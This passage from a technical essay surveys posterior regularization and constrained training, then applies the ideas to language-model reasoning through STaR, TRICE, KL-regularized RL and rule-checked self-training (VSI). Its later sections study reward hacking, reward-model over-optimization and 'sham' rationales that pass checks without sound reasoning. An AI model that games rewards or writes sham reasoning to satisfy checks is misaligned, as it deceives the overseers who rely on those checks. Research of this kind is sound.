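The most probable tagging is now "noun, verb", which is correct, but the rule did not favor it over "verb, noun". The projection doubled the probability of both, so "noun, verb" is still three times as probable, as it was before the projection. If the model had given "verb, noun" the higher probability, the projection would have made that wrong tagging the most probable one. The projection also can't raise the probability of a tagging from zero, because it only multiplies the probabilities the model already assigns.

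Other distributions satisfy the bound too, but they lie further from the model. Putting all the probability on "verb, noun" gives a distribution 2.30 nats from the model, and banning verbless taggings outright (b = 0) gives one 0.92 nats away. Allowing slack in the bound keeps the result closer to the model. With a penalty of σ = 1 per unit of slack, λ stops at 1 instead of 1.79, and verbless taggings keep 36% of the probability.

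The M-step then trains on the last column. It counts "bark" as 0.6 of a verb, where ordinary EM would have counted 0.3, and "dogs" as 0.2 instead of 0.1. The constraint therefore strengthens the wrong label for "dogs" along with the right one for "bark".

### Why the objective never falls

The full algorithm is EM with a projection in the E-step. In each round, it computes the model's posterior, projects it onto Q, and refits the model's parameters to the result.

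Ganchev and colleagues prove that J(θ) never falls from one round to the next. Suppose round t starts with parameters θ_t, and the projection picks q. Since q is the best allowed choice for θ_t, J(θ_t) equals F(q, θ_t). The M-step then changes the parameters to θ_{t+1}, which can't lower F, because the M-step picks the best parameters for q and could have kept the old ones. The next projection can't lower F either, because q is still in the allowed set and the algorithm could pick it again. So

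J(θ_{t+1}) ≥ F(q, θ_{t+1}) ≥ F(q, θ_t) = J(θ_t)

The proof depends on the allowed set staying the same. If people re-estimated the bounds each round from the model's own labels, q might no longer be allowed, and the proof would fail.

The guarantee also covers only J. The algorithm can settle on a mediocre solution that no small change improves. L(θ) can fall while J rises, if the KL term falls by more. Accuracy can also fall while J rises, because J measures accuracy only as well as the data and the constraints do.

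### Word alignment

Ganchev and colleagues tested the method on the English and French records of the Canadian parliament. They trained a hidden Markov model on 100,000 sentence pairs and compared its word links with human ones. One constraint required each source word to have at most one link on average. For another, they trained an English-to-French model and a French-to-English model together and required each link to have the same probability under both models.

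Both constraints improved precision (the share of predicted links that are correct) and recall (the share of correct links that the model finds). The model's translation table also became much sharper. The average uncertainty about how a word translates was 2.0 to 2.6 bits under EM, depending on the translation direction, and fell to 0.6 bits with the one-link constraint. The model has no parameter for one-to-one translation, so it must have learned this preference through its ordinary parameters.

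*Learning Tractable Word Alignment Models with Complex Constraints* (Graça, Ganchev and Taskar, 2010) extended the test to six language pairs in both directions. For a fair comparison, each model was set to find the same share of correct links as IBM Model 4, a more complex system in wide use. Relative to the plain model, average precision was 11% higher with the one-link constraint and 14% higher with the agreement constraint. The constrained models beat IBM Model 4 in nine of the twelve cases. On rare English and French words, where the garbage collector effect is worst, precision rose by up to 50 percentage points, with a slight loss of recall.

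They also measured how often links were one-to-one, with the one-link constraint active both in training and at prediction time.

| Language pair | Plain model | With constraint | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 78% | 97.3% | 98.1% |
| English–Portuguese | 84.7% | 95.8% | 90.8% |

The French result is close to ideal, but on Portuguese the constraint turned a shortfall of 6 points into an excess of 5. The bound came from a general fact about translation, and it was too strict for some of the text because some words translate as several words. In one French example, "met" corresponds to "est ouverte", and the constrained models lose this correct link.

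The projection was also slow to compute accurately. In a test on 10,000 sentence pairs with the agreement constraint, training took 14 minutes when Graça and colleagues stopped the search for λ early, and 4 hours and 14 minutes when they continued to a precise answer. The area under the precision-recall curve was 70% with the rough answer and 85% with the precise one, so stopping early lost much of the benefit.

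### Part-of-speech induction

In another experiment, a model had to discover parts of speech without labels. Most words have only one or two possible tags. "Run", for example, can be a noun or a verb but never an adverb. However, EM tends to assign most of the tags to each word some of the time.

For each word, the constraint feature in this experiment adds up the highest probability that each tag reaches at any occurrence of the word. A word that is always a noun scores 1, and a word that is certainly a noun in one place and certainly a verb in another scores 2, however often it appears. Using a new tag for a word therefore raises the total only the first time. Ganchev and colleagues penalized high totals instead of setting a fixed bound.

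*Posterior vs. Parameter Sparsity in Latent Variable Models* (Graça, Ganchev and colleagues, 2009) compares EM, posterior regularization and a Bayesian prior that pushes each tag to produce few words. The data were about 950,000 words of English, 207,000 of Portuguese and 174,000 of Bulgarian. Models trained on human labels averaged between 1.04 and 1.23 on the feature, while EM averaged between 3.51 and 4.57.

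Scoring such a model requires matching its unnamed categories to real tags. Several categories can share a tag under the lenient score, but each tag can be used only once under the strict score. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs, using each method's best setting for each row.

| Score | Language | EM | Bayesian prior | Posterior regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Portuguese | 64.0% | 63.2% | 69.2% |
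| Lenient | Bulgarian | 59.4% | 56.1% | 66.0% |
| Lenient | English | 67.5% | 68.2% | 70.2% |
| Strict | Portuguese | 40.4% | 51.1% | 44.5% |
| Strict | Bulgarian | 42.0% | 46.4% | 48.9% |
| Strict | English | 46.4% | 52.8% | 50.0% |

Posterior regularization beat EM in every row. Its advantage over the prior is less clear, because the prior did better on the strict score in Portuguese and English. The prior tends to create a few very large categories, which suits a score that allows only one category for all nouns. Posterior regularization spread the nouns over about four.

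On Portuguese, the prior brought the constraint feature down to about the same level as posterior regularization did, but its categories carried less information about the true tags than those of any other method, including EM. A model can therefore assign few tags per word, as good taggers do, and still tag badly.

The same approach later worked for grammar. *Posterior Sparsity in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing* (Gillenwater, Ganchev and colleagues, 2011) limited how many kinds of grammatical link, such as an adjective depending on a noun, a parser could use. Across 12 languages, accuracy was an average of 6.5 points higher than with EM, and it was at least one point higher in nine of them.

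### Three related methods

Around the same time, other researchers developed methods that also learn from constraints on averages. They differ mainly in what the constraint applies to.

| Method | What the constraint applies to | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior regularization | the average under a separate distribution q | repeated passes of the original model's algorithm |
| Alternating projections | the same | the same |
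| Generalized expectation criteria | the average under the model's own predictions | for sequences, higher by a factor of at least the number of labels |
| Bayesian measurements | the hidden values themselves, measured with noise | intractable if exact; close to posterior regularization once approximated |

Generalized expectation criteria, developed by Gideon Mann and Andrew McCallum, do not use q. The objective is L(θ) minus a penalty for the distance between E_p[φ], the average under the model itself, and a target value. This is more direct, but updating the parameters requires the covariance of every constraint feature with every model feature. For a sequence with K possible labels, the time per word grows as K³ for simple constraints and K⁴ for constraints on neighboring labels, compared with K² in both cases for posterior regularization. With the 11 labels of the apartment ads, generalized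 expectation therefore takes roughly 11 times as long for simple constraints and 121 times as long for constraints on neighboring labels.

Bellare and colleagues used alternating projections on citations. They started from the principle that one should pick the least committed distribution that fits the known averages, and reached the same objective as posterior regularization. They also compared the method with generalized expectation on 200 unlabeled apartment ads. With the same constraints, alternating projections labeled 61.2% of words correctly and generalized expectation labeled 66.6%. Bellare and colleagues then added a constraint that 90% of words should have the same label as their neighbor, which raised the accuracy of alternating projections to 68.1%. Adding this constraint to generalized expectation would have been impractically slow.

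*Learning From Measurements in Exponential Families* (Liang, Jordan and Klein, 2009) treats a constraint as a noisy measurement of the hidden labels. An ordinary label is a measurement of one example, while a constraint such as "the word *bedroom* is labeled as size at least 90% of the time" is a measurement of many. The same framework can therefore use both, and it can also estimate which measurement would be most worth making next.

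Constraining the average of hidden values is weaker than constraining the values themselves. Suppose "bedroom" appears 100 times and 90 of those should have the label "size". A distribution with a 90% chance that all 100 have the label and a 10% chance that none do has the right average, so posterior regularization would accept it. An exact measurement with little noise would reject it, because neither outcome has 90. But the exact calculation ties all the labels in the data together and is intractable. Liang and colleagues approximate it by using a single best setting of the parameters and replacing the measured total with its average, which gives an objective like that of posterior regularization. Ganchev and colleagues show that CoDL is a further approximation, in which q must put all its probability on one labeling.

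### The gap between q and the trained model

Posterior regularization guarantees that q satisfies the constraints, but q is only a tool for training. People usually want to use the model, p, and nothing guarantees that p satisfies the constraints.

Hughes, Weiner and colleagues (2017) make this objection in *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models* for models that predict a label from data through a hidden variable. For instance, a model might sort patients' records into hidden topics and use the topics to predict an outcome. Suppose the constraint requires the hidden variable to predict the label well. During training, q can depend on both the record and the label, so it can satisfy the constraint by choosing whichever topic fits the known outcome. For a new patient, the model has only the record, so it cannot choose the topic this way. Hughes and colleagues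 show that this version of posterior regularization amounts to ordinary training with each label repeated λ times, which does not directly train the model to predict the label from the data.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the problem with six points at positions 1 to 6 on a line, where 2, 4 and 5 are positive and the rest negative. The model has two bell-shaped clusters. If the labels are repeated enough times in training, the positive points form one cluster and the negative points the other, and each cluster predicts its label almost perfectly. But the clusters overlap so much that a point's position often doesn't show which one it belongs to, and the model gets two of the six labels wrong. A different pair of clusters, with a narrow one around 4 and 5, gets only one wrong, but no amount of label repetition produces it. They propose constraining the predictions that the model makes from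 the data alone.

Ganchev and colleagues acknowledged the gap in 2010, and their paper contains several replies. One is that the KL term pulls the model toward the allowed set, so a model that can represent the rule should learn it. The sharper translation table supports this, as do the tagging results, which came from the trained model without a projection at prediction time.

This pull is limited, though. In the "Dogs bark" example, a model that puts 0.6 on verbless taggings incurs a penalty of 0.33 nats for that sentence. If breaking the rule improves its prediction of the words by more than 0.33 nats, breaking the rule also improves the objective. Raising the weight of the KL term would increase the penalty, but the algorithm works only when that weight is 1 or less. Tightening the bound is possible, but it risks the kind of overshoot seen in Portuguese.

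Another option is to project at prediction time too, using q instead of p. This always helped in the word-alignment tests. For the one-link constraint, however, training with the constraint and predicting without it worked better than applying it only at prediction time. So the model learned something from the constraint during training that projection at prediction time couldn't provide.

Projecting at prediction time is possible only if the constraint can be checked then. Ganchev and colleagues trained Bulgarian and Spanish parsers with a constraint to keep about 90% of the grammatical links carried over from English translations. The test sentences had no translations, so the constraint could not be applied to them. The parsers still reached 66.9% accuracy in Bulgarian and 70.6% in Spanish, about three points above parsers trained on a single tree built from the same links. This is good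 evidence that a constraint can improve a model that no longer has access to it, although the experiment measured only accuracy, not how often the parsers satisfied the constraint.

The remaining option is to constrain p directly, which Ganchev and colleagues say is possible but takes more computation. Generalized expectation is a version of this approach. Even then, the constraint applies to the training data, and the model may violate it on new text.

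In the case Hughes and colleagues describe, projecting at prediction time is impossible because the constraint depends on the label the model is supposed to predict. A filter that selects rationales by comparing their answers with an answer key has the same limitation.

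## Treating a language model's reasoning as a hidden variable

A language model's rationale z is a latent variable that comes between the question x and the answer y. The model's probability of answering correctly is a sum over every rationale it might write:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x, z)

Here p(z|x) is the probability of writing rationale z, and p(y|x, z) is the probability that answer y follows it. The second factor is usually 0 or 1, because a finished rationale states its answer in the last line. *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used this formula to describe several prompting and training methods as probabilistic models whose variables are pieces of text.

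In the bus problem, the correct answer is 45. Suppose the model writes the sound rationale 30% of the time, the one with two canceling errors 20% of the time, and one that ends in a wrong number the other 50%. Then p(45|x) is 0.5. Given that the answer is 45, the posterior probability is 0.6 for the sound rationale and 0.4 for the flawed one.

The sum over all possible rationales has far too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible rationales of 100 tokens. Unlike a hidden Markov model's scores, a language model's probabilities don't split into small parts that an algorithm can add up efficiently, so methods for rationales have to use sampled rationales instead.

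### STaR as expectation-maximization

Expectation-maximization (EM) would compute the posterior p(z|x, y) in the E-step and train the model on rationales in proportion to it in the M-step. Dohan and colleagues pointed out that STaR approximates this by sampling. If the model samples rationales from its own distribution and STaR keeps those with the right answer, the kept rationales are exact samples from the posterior, because removing rationales with wrong answers doesn't change the relative frequencies of the rest. This is called rejection sampling. Fine-tuning on the kept rationales is then the M-step.

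The approximation is worst on hard questions. If the model attempts each question once and solves an easy one 90% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time, the easy question supplies 18 times as many training examples on average. EM would weight the two equally, because it maximizes the average of log p(y|x) over questions. STaR's hints are meant to produce examples for the questions the model fails, but if the hinted attempt also fails, the question drops out of the round. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, therefore describe STaR as a biased form of EM that underweights difficult examples.

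### What TRICE changed

Their own method, TRICE, stores one rationale for every question:

1. Before training, ask the model for a rationale for each question with the correct answer in the prompt, and store the result.
2. At each training step, take a batch of questions and have the current model write a new rationale for each one, this time without the answer.
3. If the new rationale reaches the right answer, store it in place of the old one. Otherwise keep the old one.
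4. Train on the stored rationales that reach the right answer.

A question that the model solves 5% of the time gets a new rationale about once in 20 attempts, but its stored rationale lets it contribute to training every time it comes up. However, stored rationales come from an earlier version of the model, so they match the current posterior only if the model changes slowly or solves the question often.

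TRICE also learns from failures. In its more elaborate version, each update makes the stored rationale more probable and the newly written one less probable, with the second change weighted by the model's estimated accuracy. This second change reduces noise without altering the average update, because the directions that raise the probability of a model's own samples average to zero. At 90% accuracy, a new correct rationale counts for a tenth of its usual weight, while a wrong one is made less probable with a weight of 0.9. The noise shrinks as the model improves and vanishes as accuracy approaches 100%.

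Phan and colleagues report that TRICE usually raised accuracy on unseen questions more than STaR did, on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. TRICE also beat fine-tuning on human-written rationales. These results make TRICE the better algorithm for maximizing p(y|x). But the bus solution with canceling errors still counts as a success under p(y|x), so sampling from the posterior more accurately also means reproducing the flawed 40% more accurately.

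### Reinforcement learning as the same procedure

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward, and by 2025 it had largely taken over from STaR-style loops for reasoning. Xu (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, a revision of a paper from 2025, reads it as EM too. Let R(z) be a reward that is never negative. The E-step forms a distribution over rationales,

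q(z) ∝ p(z|x) R(z)

and the M-step trains the model to imitate q. If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the posterior from before. If R comes from a judge that gives scores between 0 and 1, a rationale with a score of 0.8 gets twice the weight of an equally probable one with 0.4.

Xu proves that the average reward never falls if the E-step is exact and the M-step makes any improvement. The practical algorithm departs from this by estimating q from samples and subtracting the average reward, which gives below-average rationales negative weights that no probability distribution can have. In tests on four Qwen2.5 models and two sets of math problems, it beat GRPO in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by about two points or less. In one of the seven, GRPO failed to learn at all. So the EM reading leads to a workable algorithm, but the tests mainly measured final answers and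 provide little evidence about the quality of the rationales.

Xu's objective also differs slightly from TRICE's, because it averages the reward over questions, whereas TRICE averages log p(y|x). Unlike TRICE's objective, Xu's therefore gives more weight to questions the model already solves, as STaR does without hints.

### The reward formula and the projection

Most reinforcement learning from human ratings, and some of it on reasoning, includes a penalty that keeps the model near a reference model, usually the one that training started from. If π is the trained model's distribution and π_ref the reference, the objective is

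E_π[r(z)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets how expensive it is to move away. The best possible π has a simple form:

π*(z) = π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, put both terms of the objective under one average:

β E_π[ r(z)/β − log(π(z)/π_ref(z)) ]

From the definition of π*, r(z)/β equals log(π*(z)/π_ref(z)) + log Z. Substituting this cancels π_ref and leaves

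β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the derivation line by line. The result predates that paper, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a belief update in which π_ref is the prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an answer key.

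Posterior regularization arrived at nearly the same expression. Its projection gives each value of the latent variable its old probability times exp(−λφ), where φ is the constraint feature and λ the multiplier. Set the reward to −φ and β to 1/λ, and the two formulas are identical. If there is also a task reward r, such as a matching answer, the solution is

π*(z) ∝ π_ref(z) exp((r(z) − λφ(z))/β)

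Posterior regularization guarantees the constraint only for q, a distribution separate from the model. In reinforcement learning, π is the model itself, so the constraint applies directly to what the model writes, at least on the training questions.

### Filters, penalties and learned multipliers

This correspondence puts three common ways of restricting rationales on one scale.

| What the training does | Bound on violations | Multiplier λ |
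|---|---|---|
| Discards rationales that break the rule | zero | infinite |
| Subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward | none stated | fixed in advance |
| Adjusts the penalty until a stated limit holds | chosen in advance | learned |

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the claim in the top row, that the filtered model is the closest to the original in KL divergence of all distributions that never break the rule. The filtered model also keeps the original odds between any two rationales that pass.

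Dymetman also gives a formula for the multiplier when the feature is a simple pass or fail. If a share A of the model's outputs passes at the start and the target is μ, then

λ = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − A)/A)

Reaching 90% compliance requires a λ of about 4.4 for a model that starts at 10%, about 2.2 for one that starts at 50%, and 0 for one already at 90%. The effect of a fixed penalty therefore depends on the model's starting compliance and changes as the model improves.

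Constrained training avoids this by learning λ, usually with a small adjustment after each batch:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(E[φ] − b))

where b is the allowed average and α the step size. The bracket is the slope that posterior regularization follows when it solves for λ.

Safe RLHF uses this method to limit harmful responses. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, one model scores helpfulness, another scores harm, and training maximizes the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score under a threshold. Later variants replace the limit on the average with stricter requirements, such as a limit that holds with high probability.

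### Constraints on over-optimized reward models

A reward model predicts how people would rate a response. Training a language model to raise this predicted rating typically improves its responses up to a point, after which the predicted rating keeps rising while real quality falls. This is called over-optimization, a form of reward hacking.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried using constraints to stop at that point. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for matching the wording of a reference reply and another for matching its intent. They treated an average of other automatic text metrics as the true measure of quality. They first trained on each reward alone and found the reward level at which quality peaked, which they call a proxy point. Because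 the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of levels differed from the two separate peaks.

They then trained the model to stay as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while holding each reward at its proxy point. The multipliers could go negative here, so training pushed a reward back down if it overshot. This method scored higher than ordinary training with fixed weights, with the same number of preliminary tuning runs for both. It was also more stable when training ran three times as long. Another version, which maximized the rewards and used the constraints only as caps, did worse than the best constrained methods. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable optimization.

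The method requires knowing where the proxy points are. Raising the thresholds by 10% made the final quality worse, and lowering them by 10% made it level off too early. Finding the right values required repeated access to the true measure, which people training a real model lack. One variant searches for the thresholds within a single run, but it also needs the true measure.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) retested the idea on a model with seven billion parameters. A larger reward model stood in for human judgment, and smaller ones served as proxies. The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the larger model's rating kept changing. Dai and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to tune this one carefully. Even so, their result shows that quality can change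 while the proxy reward is held steady.

A more targeted approach constrains only the part of the reward that the model is exploiting. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstruct a reward function from a trained model's behavior, split it into features, and flag those that are unusually active on known examples of hacking. One of their four remedies uses a learned multiplier to limit the flagged features to 10–20% of their original contribution. They report that the remedies reduce hacking and keep other abilities within 3% of the original model's. The method needs examples of the hack, so it can't find one that nobody has noticed.

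Beigi and colleagues also say that the learned multiplier guarantees the limit is met once training converges. That claim is optimistic for large models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual guarantees apply to an average over all the models produced during training, but people deploy only the last one.

### Sound and sham rationales

Even a constraint that works perfectly can let reasoning get worse. Suppose a supervisor adds a rule to the bus problem that every line of arithmetic must be correct. The model writes three kinds of rationale:

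- *Rule-breaking* rationales contain an arithmetic error, like the one with "50 − 12 = 28". They make up 60%.
- *Sound* rationales work the problem out: 50 − 12 = 38, and 38 + 7 = 45. They make up 30%.
- *Sham* rationales only look compliant. For example, the model guesses 45 and writes "40 + 5 = 45", which is correct arithmetic but has nothing to do with the bus. They make up 10%.

The supervisor allows violations in 20% of rationales. The numbers are the same as in the "Dogs bark" example, so λ is again ln 6, and the projection gives 20% rule-breaking, 60% sound and 20% sham rationales. The share of sound reasoning has doubled, which is a gain. But the feature has the same value for sound and sham reasoning, so the sham share has doubled too, and the odds of sound to sham are still 3 to 1. Filtering out every violation would give the same odds, with 75% sound and 25% sham.

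Suppose we add a reward that slightly favors the sham rationales, perhaps because a judge gives short answers higher scores. Each round, this reward doubles their weight relative to the other two kinds, and each round uses the previous round's model as its reference.

| | Rule-breaking | Sound | Sham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After projection | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| After one round of reward | 16.7% | 50% | 33.3% |
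| After two rounds | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| After three rounds | 8.3% | 25% | 66.7% |

After two rounds, sham rationales are the most common kind, and after three, the model gives sound reasoning less often than it did before training. Measured violations keep falling over the same period. They are below the limit from the first round of reward onward, so no further penalty is needed, and someone monitoring only the constraint would see steady improvement.

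The constraint still helped. Without it, the same three rounds of reward would leave only 17.6% of the rationales sound.

A difference in reward of Δr multiplies the weight of sham rationales by exp(Δr/β), so with β at 0.1, a difference of only 0.07 doubles it. This becomes dangerous when the reference is updated repeatedly, because the doubling compounds. If the reference stayed fixed at the original model, the weight would double only once. With the limit on violations in force, training would then settle at 48% sound and 32% sham rationales, however long it ran. This is a good argument for keeping the reference fixed, as CoDL did.

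*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that repeated rounds of KL-regularized training preserve the reference model's proportions among outputs with equal reward. In theory, then, repetition doesn't make flawed reasoning more common if it earns the same reward as sound reasoning. This fits the results of Ding and colleagues, who trained with an outcome check and found that the share of correct answers reached by flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

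### What doesn't carry over

The older methods computed their projections exactly or nearly so, but training on rationales can only reweight the ones the model writes. If one rationale in a thousand is sound, eight attempts have less than a 1% chance of including one, so most rounds produce no sound rationale to strengthen. The multiplier, λ, is also updated from noisy estimates on small batches. This matters because the word-alignment models lost much of their benefit when the search for λ stopped early. Moskovitz and colleagues had to restrict the range of their multipliers to keep training stable.

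The model may also be unable to represent the projection, even if training could compute it. Dymetman illustrates this with strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that are valid if the first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first symbol when it chooses the last. The projection would spread its probability over all nine valid strings. With λ at 5, the trained model put 97% on 000, 111 and 222, and with λ at 10 it put 97% on 000 alone. Repeating one symbol is the easiest way for such a model to produce valid strings. Real language models can use much more of the preceding text, so this toy example shows that the effect can happen but not how strong it is in practice. Still, it means the 3-to-1 odds in the example above are a best case. If sham rationales are easier to produce reliably, heavy pressure to comply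 can favor them even when the reward doesn't.

A bigger problem is that most features of a rationale are only proxies for good reasoning. In *LIFT* (2026), a model trained only to satisfy wording rules shortened its typical answer from 114 words to 18 and often ignored the question. Wang and colleagues point out that limiting how strongly training optimizes a reward doesn't fix an unreliable one.

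Finally, the model can change how it satisfies a feature. The citation model could only rearrange a fixed list of fields, but a language model can produce kinds of text that nobody considered when writing the rule. Dai and colleagues measured a version of this. Their proxy reward model agreed with the larger one on 75.9% of comparisons when the responses used only word choices that its training data supported. For other responses, agreement fell to 58.1%, close to the 50% expected by chance. These responses became more common as training went on, so the score became a worse measure of quality.

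### Rationales written with the answer in view

STaR's hinted rationales and TRICE's starting rationales both come from a model that has the correct answer in its prompt. This differs from sampling from the posterior p(z|x, y), which contains only rationales that the model might write unaided, in their usual proportions. A model with the answer in its prompt can write rationales it would almost never produce otherwise, such as "we need to get to 45, and 40 + 5 is 45". TRICE reduces this problem by replacing each starting rationale as soon as the model solves the question by itself, but the starting rationale stays for questions the model never solves.

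The answer can also be used to grade rationales instead of to generate them. *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model write rationales without the answer and keeps the correct ones. It then compares each token's probability with and without the answer in the prompt, and strengthens the tokens that the answer makes more probable. This raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on six sets of math problems from 32.9% to 39.6%, compared with 36.2% for GRPO. Zhu and colleagues prove that training toward the true posterior follows the same gradient as raising log p(y|x), but in practice they have to approximate the posterior using the model with the answer in its prompt.

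Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a visible answer shapes the reasoning. They gave a model chat questions together with finished responses, and asked for reasoning that led from one to the other. They used three measures:

- *Lexical anchoring* is the share of the response's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning.
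- *Trajectory anchoring* is how much more certain the model is about each next token when it has the response in its prompt.
- *Probabilistic anchoring* is how much easier the response is to predict from the reasoning than from the question alone.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end, an obvious remedy, made its reasoning mention the answer slightly less but depend on it more. Lexical anchoring fell from 41.9 to 40.2, on a scale adjusted for comparison, while trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5. In the terms of the earlier example, the instruction constrained a surface feature and produced more sham reasoning. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear, a suggestive analogy that they did not test.

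They then had a large model write reasoning for 100,000 chat questions with the responses in view, and trained smaller models on that reasoning. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 70.0 to 33.3 on the 2025 AIME and from 58.1 to 49.5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Peng and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use, because the small model learns to reason as if it had the answer and then has to work without it. Hughes and colleagues made the same objection to posterior regularization.

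The AIME result probably overstates the effect. The chat questions contained little competition math, so training on them might have hurt the score whoever wrote the reasoning, and the AIME test had no comparison group trained on reasoning written without the answer. A smaller test on open-ended chat prompts did have such a group. It scored 45.2, while models trained on reasoning written with the answer scored 44.0, a much smaller loss than on AIME. STaR provides evidence against a loss, since its hints raised accuracy. However, STaR used hints only for questions the model had failed, while all the reasoning in Peng and colleagues' training data was written with the answer in view.

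The paper's remedy is to have the model first outline abstract steps without values, such as "plan" or "calculate the ratio", and then fill them in. This reduced all three kinds of anchoring, with trajectory anchoring falling to 33.3. Training on reasoning from a model fine-tuned to work this way raised the AIME score from 33.3 to 44.2, still far below the untrained model's 70.0. The answer stays in the prompt, and 45% of the outlined reasoning still depended heavily on it by at least one of the two deeper measures, compared with 62% without the outline.

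## Checking reasoning steps with fixed rules

A program can check some parts of a rationale without using another model as a judge. For example, it can recompute 50 − 12 or flag a fractional number of passengers on a bus. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) introduces Verified Self-Improvement (VSI), a self-training loop built around such checks. VSI is the modern method most similar to constraint-driven learning (CoDL), because it uses a few hand-written rules to select which of the model's own outputs to train on.

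VSI is cruder than CoDL in two ways. CoDL searched for the best labeling under the rules, so it could repair a bad one, while VSI can only discard a bad rationale. VSI also fine-tunes the previous round's model each round, without mixing in anything from the original model to limit drift.

### The four checks

VSI keeps a solution only if it passes all of these:

1. *Correct answer.* The final number matches the answer key.
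2. *Arithmetic.* The program finds every equation of the form A + B = C (or with −, × or ÷) and recomputes it. At least 80% must be right.
3. *Consistent values.* The program records statements like "total = 100" and "there are 12 apples". It rejects the solution if the same name reappears three or more steps later with a value that differs by more than 50%. It ignores changes between neighboring steps, which are usually legitimate updates.
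4. *Domain rules.* Counts can't be negative, people and objects come in whole numbers, and parts must add up to the whole where the program can tell what the parts are.

The bus solution with two canceling errors fails the second check, but the sham rationale "40 + 5 = 45" passes every check. The checks compare the numbers in a solution with each other and with the answer key, but not with the story in the question, so they can't verify that a step uses the right quantities.

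The arithmetic check also misses some errors. A solution with five equations can pass with one wrong, and a solution with no readable equations passes automatically, even if it contains a mistake like "five times three is twenty". In the first round, about 22% of the solutions with correct answers had no readable equations. All of them passed, compared with about 80% of the rest.

This incentive is risky because models learn to exploit lenient verifiers, as *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found. But after five rounds of VSI, only 11.6% of correct-answer solutions had no readable equations, compared with 20.9% after five rounds with an outcome check. This is fairly good evidence that the model didn't learn to hide its arithmetic. It did write more equations per solution (5.8 on average, against 4.4), which makes its work easier to check but also makes it easier for a solution with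 a single error to pass the 80% threshold.

### Five rounds on grade-school math

Zhang tested VSI on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a four-billion-parameter reasoning model. In each of five rounds, the model wrote eight solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, and a filter selected which to train on. The table compares four filters. The majority-vote filter keeps solutions that reach the model's most common answer to a problem, so it doesn't need an answer key. The last column shows scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems that the model didn't train on. Before training, the model scored 80.5% on GSM8K and 45.5% on MATH-500.

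| Filter | Solutions kept in round 1 | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 3 | GSM8K, round 5 | MATH-500, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,473 | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Majority vote | 47,561 | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Outcome check | 46,836 | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| All four checks | 30,983 | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 51.2% |

VSI rejected about 34% of the solutions that the outcome check kept. It was slightly behind the outcome check after one round, but it kept improving while the outcome check stalled. The constraints in Carlson and colleagues' experiment also mattered more in later rounds.

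The last two rows give the most useful comparison, because the unfiltered loop's collapse may be partly due to its smaller training set. It trained on only one solution per problem, a sixth as many as the outcome check kept. VSI beat the outcome check by 5.2 points with a third fewer examples. Zhang puts the noise from repeating an evaluation at one or two points, so the gap is probably real, although this doesn't cover differences between training runs.

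The pass rates cast some doubt on Zhang's description of the rejected third as "lucky guesses". In the first round, 84.1% of correct-answer solutions passed the arithmetic check, 87.2% passed the consistency check and 91.8% passed the domain rules. If failures on the three checks were unrelated, 67.3% would pass all of them, which is close to the actual 66.3%. So a solution that failed one check was no more likely than any other to fail a second. I would expect badly reasoned solutions to fail several at once, but the checks may simply catch different kinds of mistakes.

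Zhang also checked 100 rejected solutions by hand and estimated that the filter wrongly rejected 1.8% of solutions from the VSI model in round 5, and 2.8% from the model trained with an outcome check. These are probably shares of all correct-answer solutions, not of the rejected ones, because a sample of 100 can't directly produce a figure of 1.8%. The arithmetic check rejected 9.1% of the VSI model's correct-answer solutions in that round, so if the estimate refers to those rejections, about one in five was a mistake. The audit didn't cover accepted solutions, so it doesn't show how many flawed ones passed the filter.

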